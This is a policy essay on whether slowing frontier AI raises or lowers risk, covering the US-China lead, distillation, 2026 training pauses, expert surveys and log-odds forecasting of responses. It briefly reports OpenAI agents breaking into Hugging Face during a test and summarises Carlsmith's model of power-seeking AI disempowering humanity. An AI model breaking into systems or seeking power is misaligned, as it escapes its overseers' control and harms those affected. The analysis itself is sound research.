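ChinaTalk's December 2026 analysis relies on two estimates, one of them from Epoch AI, which found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023 on its capabilities index, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Epoch dates models by their public release, but American companies often keep their best models private for months, so ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead. That would make the lead about nine months, but the article's own summary gives six to seven.

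The gap is smaller on other measures. The UK's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind on hacking tasks, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimated the gap at 4.4 months based on the length of tasks models can complete.

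The other estimate comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, which calculated that leading American developers had about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones and that this should give them a lead of about 13 months. It attributed the difference between that figure and the actual gap to distillation, which it thought saved Chinese developers about 6.5 months. ChinaTalk uses "drafting" to mean everything a follower gains from being behind, including cheaper training data and proven techniques, and suspects that it is worth slightly more than 6.5 months.

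IFP's figures are consistent with each other. A 16-fold advantage in computing power is four doublings, so a 13-month lead implies that each doubling is worth 3.25 months. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips, which is two doublings, or 6.5 months. But the estimated lead depends on the ratio of computing power, and *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage at about nine to one, which by the same rule is worth only about 10 months.

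The estimate for distillation is less certain, because IFP calibrated it partly on DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. But the small model learned from DeepSeek's own system, with full access to the reasoning. A Chinese company trying to reach the frontier by copying Claude has a much harder task.

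In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) accepts that training on a frontier model's output is an efficient way to start teaching reasoning, but denies that it is the main source of Chinese progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the benefits of the copying Anthropic reported as very mixed. Saif Khan, an expert on technology policy, told Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation. He has also written for IFP, so this may not be an independent check.

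Events in late 2026 provide a partial test of the claim that Chinese developers depend on American work. Anthropic and OpenAI began hiding their models' full reasoning and blocking suspicious users, and Anthropic reported early signs that copiers were collecting 90% to 99% less data. The United States also tightened its rules on Chinese companies renting chips elsewhere in Asia. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives an estimate that the gap between American and Chinese models could grow to nine months. A wider gap would support the claim, but it would not show how much of the dependence is on distillation, since the chip restrictions came at about the same time.

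Competitors may also continue to copy models. Resellers offer access to Claude through other countries, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Hiding a model's reasoning does the least to prevent copying of its programming ability, because customers still see the code and most of the model's actions, and a competitor can test the code.

### What an American slowdown would cost

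Amodei's limit lets American developers delay until they have used up their lead. If Chinese developers kept their speed, a seven-month lead would allow a seven-month delay. If they lost half a month of progress for every month that Americans lost, the same lead would allow 14 months. The half-month figure is illustrative. IFP estimated how much of the gap copying closes, not how much a follower would slow if the leader did.

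A limit on computing power would shorten the American lead by less than it seems, because each doubling of computing power adds the same number of months. The table uses IFP's figures to show where the lead would eventually settle if American developers gave up part of their computing power. It covers two cases, one in which copying always takes 6.5 months off the lead and one in which it always closes half the gap.

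| Computing power Americans keep | Advantage over Chinese developers | Lead if copying is worth 6.5 months | Lead if copying closes half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 to 1 | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 to 1 | 3.3 months | 4.9 months |
| A quarter | 4 to 1 | None | 3.3 months |

ChinaTalk concludes that such a limit would erase a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it. That is reasonable for moderate cuts, but for deep cuts it depends on an untested assumption. Parrack also considers what would happen if China pooled its chips and the United States did not. If a nine-to-one American advantage were spread equally over four developers, each would have 2.25 times as much computing power as a single Chinese project. By IFP's rule, that is a lead of less than four months, even before accounting for any copying.

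Delaying releases instead of limiting computing power protects the lead only to the extent that Chinese developers learn from released models. If they learned nothing from them, a six-month delay would leave Chinese models about level with the best ones available to the public, and customers would have a good reason to switch.

These estimates all measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that the time a lagging developer will need to reach the current frontier is different and more uncertain. For example, a developer seven months behind would need 14 months if it could advance only half as fast without a leader to follow.

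Some Chinese executives doubt that copying other firms' models can put them ahead. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming banned the company's AI division from distilling other firms' models, partly because he thought copying could at best keep narrowing the gap with the leaders and that overtaking them that way would be difficult. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* likewise concludes that companies short of computing power would have a chance of overtaking the leaders only with better algorithms and data of their own.

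A slowdown that lasts for years puts the lead over China at greater risk. The Decoder reported that Yao Shunyu, the chief AI scientist at the Chinese company Tencent, gave three to five years as a realistic time for China to catch up. Chinese chip factories would also have that long to improve. A long slowdown could also push companies like ByteDance to develop the original methods they now lack. The case that the lead can survive is therefore much stronger for a six-month pause than for a five-year one.

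### What rivals did during the 2026 pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some work in 2026. In August OpenAI paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that prepares its models for release, and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that the company had paused its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused more of its training after another incident and shelved a model planned for October.

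The rivals did not clearly match these pauses. Anthropic's pause overlapped with OpenAI's, but incidents in Anthropic's own tests explain it better than OpenAI's example does. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported Amodei's call for a slower pace. OpenAI also promised to match Anthropic's pledge to let independent evaluators work inside the company, which commits it to more scrutiny but doesn't require it to slow down.

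Rivals mostly carried on. DeepSeek released an experimental model on 21 August, according to Bloomberg. Reuters reported the launch of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and 9to5Google reported the announcement of Google's Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, days after OpenAI's second pause became public. These launches do not show that anyone exploited the pauses, because a company that launches a model within weeks of a rival's pause must have nearly finished it beforehand. Evidence that a competitor enlarged a training run or started one early because OpenAI had stopped would be stronger, but nobody seems to have published any.

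Late in the year, according to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 was the leading public model, scoring 65 on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. If OpenAI's restraint did help a rival take the lead, that rival had also published safety commitments. But pauses of a few weeks in part of a company's training are weak evidence of what would happen if one developer stopped for a year.

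The Chinese response was only verbal. Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* recounts that China Daily, a state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal a "self-serving bid for profit". Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told Qi that no company would slow down, because each wanted the others to slow down while it kept going. He was partly wrong, since OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused some training, but a rival who believes him has no reason to match a pause.

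### Whether the other developers are less careful

Chinese developers seem to protect their models less well against misuse. The most direct evidence is SaferAI's finding that GLM-5.2 refused none of the dangerous requests SaferAI gave it. Anthropic says Chinese companies were releasing nearly frontier models without guardrails, but it said this while defending measures against its own competitors. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that American developers founded, warns that people who copy a model's abilities may not copy its safety measures. This is plausible, since a company that collects Claude's answers to programming problems learns nothing about when Claude refuses. The company could still add its own safeguards.

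The case is weaker for accidents. ChinaTalk cites evidence that Chinese developers rush their models out, which leaves less time for testing, but a model can also do damage before release, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during a test. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours, and DeepSeek had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic at the end of 2025, according to Qian. The Chinese companies can probably afford fewer safety specialists, but they also have less computing power to build something dangerous.

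The best-known accidents so far happened at the supposedly careful companies. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) cites the attack on Hugging Face and the incidents with Anthropic's Mythos model as reasons for stronger safeguards. More capable systems can do more damage, and American companies may disclose more. Kendra Schaefer, a researcher at the consultancy Trivium, expects China would respond to a serious AI incident by closing itself off instead of sharing what happened. The lack of reported Chinese accidents is therefore poor evidence that Chinese developers are careful.

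Chinese developers could also quickly become more or less careful. Schaefer thinks Beijing takes AI risk seriously and plans much more regulation, but rejects the idea that Chinese progress is the problem. A co-founder of Z.ai predicted in June that China would have a model as capable as Mythos before the end of the year. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* considers whether the government would then license such models, lock them down or let companies release them freely.

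### Low, middle and high values

A restriction that completely stops a kind of work where it applies backfires if the share that moves elsewhere, L, is greater than h/k, the old hazard divided by the new one. Multiplying L by k/h gives the remaining danger as a percentage of the original. The table shows the result for low, middle and high values of L and k/h. The low value of L roughly fits training, as explained below, and the high one is close to the share of Germany's lost nuclear output that hard coal replaced. The other values are illustrations.

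| Share of the work that moves | New developers equally dangerous | Twice as dangerous | Five times as dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 10% | 25% |
| 25% | 25% | 50% | 125% |
| 60% | 60% | 120% | 300% |

Chip supplies limit how much training can move to China. Suppose American developers halted a kind of training and Chinese developers doubled theirs in response, which would be very hard given their shortage of chips. If the Chinese developers had a sixteenth of the Americans' computing power, they would replace about 6% of the halted work, and the halt would increase risk only if their training were more than 16 times as dangerous per unit. At Parrack's nine-to-one ratio, it would have to be more than nine times as dangerous. If Chinese progress slowed because there was less American work to follow, the halt would reduce risk in both countries. Chinese companies could get around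 the limit by renting the chips that American ones stopped using, so a halt would be safer with controls on renting in place.

This calculation assumes that danger grows in proportion to computing power. If most of the danger comes from whoever reaches some ability first, what matters is the chance that restraint lets a less careful rival get there first. Suppose, with invented figures, that the leader has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it hurries and 5% if it slows down, and that the rival has a 20% chance if it gets there first. Slowing down then increases the overall risk if it adds more than a one-in-three chance that the rival gets there first ((10 − 5)/(20 − 5) = 1/3). If the rival's chance of causing a catastrophe is 40%, the threshold falls to one in seven.

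Less is known about moves between American companies. If one company stops alone, its customers and researchers can go to a competitor that already has the chips. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, includes the condition that any rule should not systematically disadvantage more cautious developers and countries. A rule that covers every developer in a market meets that condition better than one company's promise, because there are fewer places for the work to move.

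The most uncertain input is k, the danger of the work once it has moved. Chip counts at least put an upper limit on L, the share of work that moves, in the case of training. For k, the refusal tests are compatible with either a twofold or a fivefold difference in danger. If a quarter of the work moved, a twofold difference would mean that the restriction had halved the danger, while a fivefold difference would mean that it had increased the danger.

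## What published forecasts and expert surveys assume about responses

Nobody has measured how dangerous AI work becomes after it moves to another developer, so estimates of total risk rely on expert judgement. Many experts have published estimates, but few have said whether they expect responses to AI risk to raise or lower that risk. Some leave responses out, and others include their effects in a single overall probability. A few assume that responses reduce risk, and even fewer allow that they might increase it.

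### The pace researchers would prefer

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. In the 2023 round, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the project asked respondents what speed of global AI progress over the next five years would make them feel "most optimistic for humanity's future". It ran the next round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The 2024 figures below come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

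| Preferred pace | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Much slower | 4.8% | 9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% | About 25% |
| Current speed | 26.9% | 29% |
| Somewhat or much faster | 38.4% | 34% |

In 2023 slightly more researchers wanted faster progress than wanted slower progress, but only 675 people answered the question, and a gap of under four points could easily be chance. By 2024 the two groups were the same size. The share wanting much slower progress changed most clearly, nearly doubling, though it was still small.

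The survey was published in 2026, but its answers date from 2024, before DeepSeek released its R1 model and the attack on Hugging Face. Only 10% of the people AI Impacts invited replied. Researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because AI Impacts drew its list from conferences where those companies now publish less.

The question's wording limits what the answers can show about backfire. In 2023 Grace and colleagues added the instruction "Assume any change in speed affects all projects equally", which excludes leakage, rivals who keep going, and companies that rush to beat a deadline. A researcher could want everyone to slow down and still think that a pause by one company would be dangerous, but the survey would record only the first opinion. The question is also about optimism in general, so someone who chose faster progress may have been thinking of new medicines,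 and may even have believed that speed makes a catastrophe more likely.

Not all researchers who see a serious danger from AI want to slow it down. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 51% gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, while 34% wanted slower progress. If the respondents to each question were representative, at least 17% of researchers gave those odds but did not choose slower progress. The figures do not show whether they thought slowing down would fail or thought the benefits of speed were worth the risk.

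A smaller poll suggests that opinion has moved since. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (Playtech) reports that the website Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in early October 2026, and almost 40% wanted to slow the most advanced AI. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping it. If this is the same poll, which seems likely, more than a tenth wanted to stop it. With 103 people, each of these figures could be off by about ten points, and a question about the most advanced systems differs from one about global progress.

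Interviews give a better idea of whether researchers worry about backfire. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but they disagreed about how to govern it, and some explained why certain remedies might be worse than the problem. The sample is too small to show how common this concern is.

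### One probability for the danger and the response

In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5%. They did not tell respondents what to assume about laws, pauses or races, so each answer depends on the respondent's own guess, which readers can't recover from the answer.

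Two researchers can give the same survey answer while expecting responses to AI risk to have opposite effects. One might think the risk would be 20% if nobody reacted, but that governments and companies will react well enough to halve it. Another might think it would be 5%, but that frightened governments will race and double it. Both would answer 10%, although the first should want stronger responses and the second should want calmer governments.

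The same problem makes changes over time hard to interpret. Portfolio reports that the median rose to 10% in the 2024 survey. Researchers may have come to see the technology as more dangerous, or they may have lost confidence that anyone would control it.

The survey used different assumptions for its dates for future abilities and its estimates of danger. Respondents assumed that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption" when estimating the date by which machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. It is unclear whether a moratorium would count as such a disruption. If it does, anyone who combines the date with the 5% is combining a forecast that assumes no moratorium with one that allows for a moratorium.

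Forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, which compares the predictions of AI experts, the public and "superforecasters" (people with unusually accurate track records), have the same difficulty. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that an earlier tournament by the institute produced an estimate of about 3% for the chance of extinction from AI this century. According to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, the institute asked its panel in 2026 about an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. As Insider.gr describes it, the question specifies no policy.

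A forecast about AI's abilities can also contain a forecast about responses to its risks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. The experts may have chosen a later date because they thought the engineering was harder, because they thought a slowdown was more likely, or both.

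### Forecasts for a world that does not respond

The AI Futures Project states its timelines on the condition that AI progress goes as fast as technically feasible. This makes the forecast clearer, because readers know that it leaves out new laws, licensing, voluntary pauses and treaties. It also means that the date is not a prediction of what will happen. If the project gave a 50% chance of some milestone by the end of 2028, and there were a 30% chance that governments would push it past that date, the actual chance would be 35%. (Both figures are invented, and the sum assumes that a slowdown is equally likely however fast AI is advancing. Fast progress would probably make one more likely, so the true figure might be lower.)

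The condition is less informative about racing. A government that pooled several companies' chips might make a faster pace feasible. Companies already going at full speed might cut safety tests out of fear of a rival, which would increase the danger but leave the date the same.

Readers easily overlook the condition. In November 2026, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* quoted Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's executive director, as saying that the intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly speed up AI research, "will be happening in 2027 after all". He may still have meant this conditionally, but an official who took it as a plain prediction could conclude that a rival will have the technology within about a year, which would be a reason to hurry.

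Individual estimates have the same problem. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several from AI researchers. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction above 10% within a decade. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Part of the gap between these figures may come from Williams's condition rather than from disagreement about the technology. Suppose he thought that regulation or a slowdown was 60% likely and would cut the danger to 15%. His overall figure would then be 37%. Those inputs are hypothetical, and his reported estimate doesn't cover how dangerous he would expect a regulated world to be.

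*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) comes closest to showing how much the condition matters. It surveyed the audience at a Harvard event, using the AI Impacts extinction question with a parenthesis about AI progress being "unimpeded". The average answer before the event was 50.5%, against 16.2% in the 2023 survey. The wording may not explain the whole gap, because people who go to such an event are probably more worried than most AI researchers, they chose from ranges instead of writing a number, and AI had advanced for more than two years between the surveys. A better test would include the word "unimpeded" for a random half of the same group. The difference between the two halves' answers would estimate how much the group expects responses to help or harm.

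### Responses that help by definition

In 2025, researchers at MIT and elsewhere ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's reasoning and then revise their answers. According to IDM, the 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The term covered $100 billion in losses as well as a million deaths. Under a scenario called "Pragmatic Mitigations", their estimates fell for all 24 risks, but five stayed above 10%, including dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and the concentration of power.

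The drop in the risk estimates is unsurprising, because *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defines the scenario as one in which organisations and governments make "pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to address AI risks". An effort that increased risk would hardly be cost-effective, so the definition excludes most backfires from the estimates. The experts were estimating how much good responses would help, which is useful for choosing priorities but does not show that they agree real responses lower risk. They rated "competitive dynamics", perhaps the most likely way for a response to do harm, among the most severe of the 24 risks.

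### A chain in which a response can push both ways

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith took a more open approach in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He broke the danger into six claims about the world by 2070 and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building powerful AI systems that plan and act for themselves becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
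| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% |
| The problem grows until humanity has lost all power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplied together, these give about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

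Carlsmith discusses competition and the chance that people will notice early failures and correct them. He includes these responses in the individual probabilities, mainly those for incentives and for the problem growing out of control. This is better than a single number because a reader can see which probabilities a response would change. For example, if an alarming accident made governments spend more on AI for fear of a rival, the second probability, for incentives, might rise from 80% to 90%. That alone would raise the total from 5.1% to 5.8%. If the same accident made everyone more watchful, the fifth probability, for the problem growing out of control, might fall from 40% to 35%. That alone would lower the total to 4.5%. Together, the two changes would leave the total at 5.1%. These changes are invented, and Carlsmith gives no separate estimate of how responses would move his figures.

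The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) used a network instead of a chain. Clarke, Cottier and colleagues (2022) drew a diagram of the disagreements in the field, in which the answer to one question affects the likely answers to others. Part of it concerns whether people could correct course if advanced systems began to misbehave. Such a correction can work or fail, but a failure leaves the danger unchanged, so it isn't a backfire. The network could represent a backfire with another arrow, for example from public alarm to government spending on faster development. A successor by Martin, Chrisman and Englander (2023) put Carlsmith's chain into software where users can enter their own probabilities. Users can model a response as harmful, but they have to know or guess that it is.

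*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that estimates of the risk of catastrophe depend heavily on assumptions about how institutions will respond. Carlsmith's method at least lets readers change those assumptions.

### Risk with a pause and risk without one

An obvious way to find out whether a response such as a pause raises or lowers risk is to ask for two forecasts, the chance of catastrophe with it and the chance without it. Forecasters already use conditional questions like these. METR (2025), an organisation that measures AI systems' abilities, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot in which 8 experts and 10 superforecasters predicted AI's effects on society if various events happened. In another study that year, the institute asked about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert's estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5%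 if AI matched a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems, and fell back to 0.4% if AI safeguards and compulsory screening of DNA orders were also in place.

The difference between a forecast that assumes a government pause and one that assumes no pause is not necessarily the effect of the pause. Governments pause for reasons, and forecasters can infer something about the danger from those reasons.

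Suppose there is a 40% chance that AI development is alarming, with frequent accidents, and a 60% chance that it is calm. In the alarming case, catastrophe is 30% likely without a pause and 20% likely with one. In the calm case, the figures are 4% and 2%. A pause lowers the risk in both cases, but governments pause 75% of the time in the alarming case and only 10% of the time in the calm one. A perfectly accurate forecaster would put the risk at 17% if there is a pause and 8% if there isn't, because most pauses happen when things are going badly.

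The error can also make a harmful pause look helpful. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the United States and China trust each other, in which case they pause 80% of the time and the risk is 5% with or without a pause. If they are hostile, they pause only 10% of the time, and a pause raises the risk from 20% to 24% because someone cheats. The risk is still lower on average when there is a pause, because most pauses happen when the two countries trust each other.

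| What leads to a pause | Forecast if there is a pause | Forecast if there is none | Actual risk if governments always paused | Actual risk if they never did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming accidents | 17% | 8% | 9% | 14% |
| Trust between rivals | 9% | 19% | 18% | 16% |

In both rows, the conditional forecasts are all correct but point in the wrong direction about the effect of a pause. More accurate forecasters would not solve this, because the question asked what a pause would indicate about the world rather than what it would change. To learn the effect, a researcher has to ask forecasters to change only the policy and hold everything else fixed, including accidents and relations between governments. A stipulated scenario like the one in the Delphi study comes closer to this, provided that the experts don't also imagine the sort of government that would adopt the policy.

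This problem affects the epidemic forecasts less than forecasts about a pause. Screening DNA orders is a specific measure with a clear mechanism, which the experts probably had in mind when they gave a lower figure. A pause could mean an inspected treaty between the United States and China, a six-month delay by one company, or an emergency order after a disaster. A forecaster who gives one figure for all of them is averaging over responses that may have opposite effects.

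## Putting a response of unknown direction into a forecast

A forecaster who doesn't know whether a response will help or harm can still include it in a forecast by estimating how likely each possible effect is and what the risk would be if it occurred. The figures in the running example below are invented.

### One response with three possible effects

Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% if nobody responds to the danger. In odds, that is 1 to 9. Forecasters often use the logarithm of the odds, called *log-odds*, because they can add and subtract effects on that scale without ever producing a probability below 0 or above 100%. Subtracting 0.7 from the log-odds roughly halves the odds, and adding 0.7 roughly doubles them. If a response shifts the log-odds by s, the risk becomes

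1 / (1 + 9e^(−s)).

The forecaster thinks the response has a 50% chance of halving the odds, a 20% chance of doing nothing and a 30% chance of doubling them.

| Effect of the response | Chance of this effect | Shift in log-odds | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | 50% | −0.7 | 5.2% |
| Does nothing | 20% | 0 | 10% |
| Harms | 30% | +0.7 | 18.3% |

The average risk is 0.5 × 5.2 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 18.3, or about 10.1%. That is slightly above the risk with no response, even though the response is more likely to help than to harm, because doubling the odds adds 8.3 points of risk and halving them removes only 4.8. At this baseline, the response raises the average risk if harm is more than about 58% as likely as help. At a baseline of 50%, the two changes are the same size, so the response would raise the average risk only if harm were more likely than help.

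The average is enough for someone who only wants to know how likely a catastrophe is, but someone choosing a policy needs the range. This response will probably either cut the risk by almost half or nearly double it, even though an average of 10.1% makes it look as if it hardly matters. A government that can redesign the response, test it on a small scale or reverse it has a lot to gain from knowing that.

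### Splitting the response into four effects

Representing a response with a single uncertain term hides why it might help or harm. Added care lowers the risk, while racing, rushing and leakage raise it. The direction of each effect is fairly predictable, and the uncertainty is mostly about its size. Rough estimates of these sizes exist, though most come from models and some are guesses.

Added care covers everything that makes AI development safer, including stopping dangerous work through restrictions. In the main calibration of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if developers kept the same speed, a shift of about −0.6 in log-odds. The paper also considers a stricter regime in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. In the lower-risk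 version of the model, this regime cuts the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 10%, a shift of −1.1, but that figure rests on a judgement by the AI Futures Project. Voluntary promises might achieve a shift of only −0.1.

Racing has the widest range of estimated effects. In the same model, developers react to more productive safety research by speeding up, which raises the 63% to 66%, or about +0.1 in log-odds. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues produces larger shifts. A warning that raised the perceived harm of losing by more than the perceived harm of a disaster increased the risk from 23% to 33%, or about +0.5. Doubling enmity increased it from 23% to 42%, or about +0.9. The record of American policy mostly shows fear of China keeping people from slowing down, which reduces the term for added care and adds nothing to the term for racing.

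Estimates of rushing for trucks ranged from 2% to 6% of ten years' sales. If AI developers rushed 5% of their work and made it twice as dangerous, they would add about 5% to the total danger, a shift of +0.05. Rushing one model in ten and making it three times as dangerous would add 20%, or about +0.2. Leakage depends on how much restricted work moves and how dangerous the new developers are. If the restricted work accounts for a fifth of the total danger and a quarter of that work moves to developers who are twice as dangerous, 10% of the total comes back. If they are five times as dangerous, 25% comes back, which is more than the restriction removed.

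| Effect | Small | Middle | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added care | −0.1 | −0.6 | −1.1 |
| Racing | 0 | +0.3 | +0.9 |
| Rushing | 0 | +0.05 | +0.2 |
| Leakage | 0 | +0.1 | +0.2 |

Suppose the small and large sizes each have a 25% chance and the middle size has 50%, and that the sizes of the effects are independent of one another. The probability-weighted average risk across the 81 combinations is 10.4%, again close to the risk with no response. The response has a 56% chance of lowering the risk and a 39% chance of raising it. There is about an 80% chance that the risk is between 5.2% and 16.1%, and the extremes are 3.6% and 26.9%.

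The split also lets a policymaker see which effect is worth preventing.

| Effects that the response avoids | Average risk |
|---|---|
| None | 10.4% |
| Rushing and leakage | 8.9% |
| Racing | 7.1% |

A rule that covers every developer, without grandfathering, might nearly prevent rushing and leakage. Preventing racing would probably take an agreement that rivals can verify. The case for putting racing first depends heavily on the +0.9, which comes from a model. If racing could never add more than 0.3, preventing rushing and leakage would lower the average risk to 7.5%, almost as much as preventing racing would.

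### Four errors

Averaging can hide uncertainty about whether a response raises or lowers risk. In the running example, the average shift in log-odds is −0.14. Applying it to the baseline gives 8.8%, which makes the response look mildly helpful. Averaging the risk after each possible shift gives the correct figure, 10.1%. The two results differ because equal shifts in log-odds do not produce equal changes in risk. Averaging can also hide disagreement among experts. If half of a panel is sure the response will help and half is sure it will harm, their average forecast is 11.8%, which none of them believes.

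Another error is to count a response twice. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk from AI over the next century at about one in ten, which already allowed for the efforts he expected people to make. A reader who lowers that figure because people will probably respond is counting those efforts again. In the running example, a helpful response lowers the risk from 10% to 5.2%. Someone who mistakes the 5.2% for the baseline and applies the response again gets 2.7%. The mistake may not show up in the average, because applying all three possible effects twice still gives about 10.1%, though the range then runs from 2.7% to 31%. A forecaster can prevent this by defining the baseline as the risk if only the measures in force on a given date continue.

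Ord also separates two reasons why a risk estimate may fall. Countries may lower the risk from climate change by cutting their emissions, or scientists may find that the climate is less sensitive to emissions than they had feared, in which case the risk was lower all along. A forecaster who lowers an AI risk estimate after a new law has to decide which kind of change occurred, because the term for the response should include only changes that the law caused.

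Forecasters can also wrongly treat directions as independent when one cause sets them all. Suppose five countries each respond separately, and each response shifts the log-odds by −0.14, 0 or +0.14, with the same 50%, 20% and 30% chances. If the directions are independent, the chance that the total risk exceeds 15% is only about 1%, since nearly all the responses would have to raise the risk. If one cause sets all five directions, the chance is 30%. A forecaster who spreads a response over five years faces the same problem.

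The directions probably share causes. A war or an alarming accident could push several governments towards racing at once, and one government's decision to race could frighten others into following. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found that most current models assume their inputs are independent, which they call "rarely justified". Correcting this takes a lot of work, because five inputs have ten pairs that might be related and ten inputs have 45. The four-way split above makes the same assumption. If whatever makes governments more careful also makes them more afraid of each other, large values of care and racing would tend to occur together, and the range would be narrower.

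Finally, a forecaster may treat a response's direction as fixed when it depends on conditions. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, closely matched states may fear being overtaken more than they fear catastrophe, while a clear leader may pause. *Prizes, Shared Hazard* gives an exact condition for how rivals react when one of three equally matched developers slows down slightly. If the prize for leading the market is more than three times the value a company keeps whether or not it wins, the rivals slow down too. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. With four developers, the threshold is eight times.

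The benefit of delay also depends on how long the takeoff lasts and how much developers learn in the extra time. A month's delay gives developers more safety knowledge, but it also leaves people exposed for longer to the systems already in use. In the same paper's calibration, the knowledge gained from a month's delay lowers cumulative hazard by about 11 points whether the takeoff lasts 9 months or 18. The added exposure raises it by 2.6 points in the 18-month takeoff and 6.4 in the 9-month one, so delay helps much less when the takeoff is short. If the extra time brought no safety knowledge, delay would increase the danger.

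To add such a condition to the running example, suppose there is a 60% chance that one side has a clear lead and a 40% chance that the race is close.

| State of the race | Response helps | Does nothing | Harms | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear lead | 75% | 20% | 5% | 6.8% |
| Close | 12.5% | 20% | 67.5% | 15.0% |

Together these give the original 50%, 20% and 30%, and the original average of 10.1%. But anyone who keeps using 10.1% after the lead has disappeared will underestimate the risk by about five percentage points.

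### What knowing the direction is worth

Suppose a government can choose whether to adopt the response. Without further information, it has little reason to adopt it, since the average risk is 10.1% with the response and 10% without it. If it could learn the direction first, it would adopt the response only when it helps. The risk would then be 5.2% half of the time and 10% the other half, an average of 7.6%. Learning the direction would therefore reduce the average risk by 2.4 percentage points, even though the response itself has almost no effect on average.

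Real research is less reliable. Suppose a study has an 80% chance of reporting that the response helps if it does help, a 50% chance if it has no effect, and a 20% chance if it does harm. If the government follows the study, the average risk is 8.6%.

| What the government learns before choosing | Average risk | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0% | None |
| The result of the imperfect study | 8.6% | 1.4 points |
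| Whether the race is close | 8.1% | 1.9 points |
| The direction of the response | 7.6% | 2.4 points |

On these figures, finding out whether the race is close gives about four-fifths of the benefit of knowing the direction. This is encouraging because researchers can estimate the gap between rivals now, while they may never observe directly whether a response raised the risk. But they also need to know how the direction depends on the gap, which is less certain. The information has no value if the government will go ahead regardless, and the imperfect study would not be worth waiting for if the delay added more than 1.4 points of risk.

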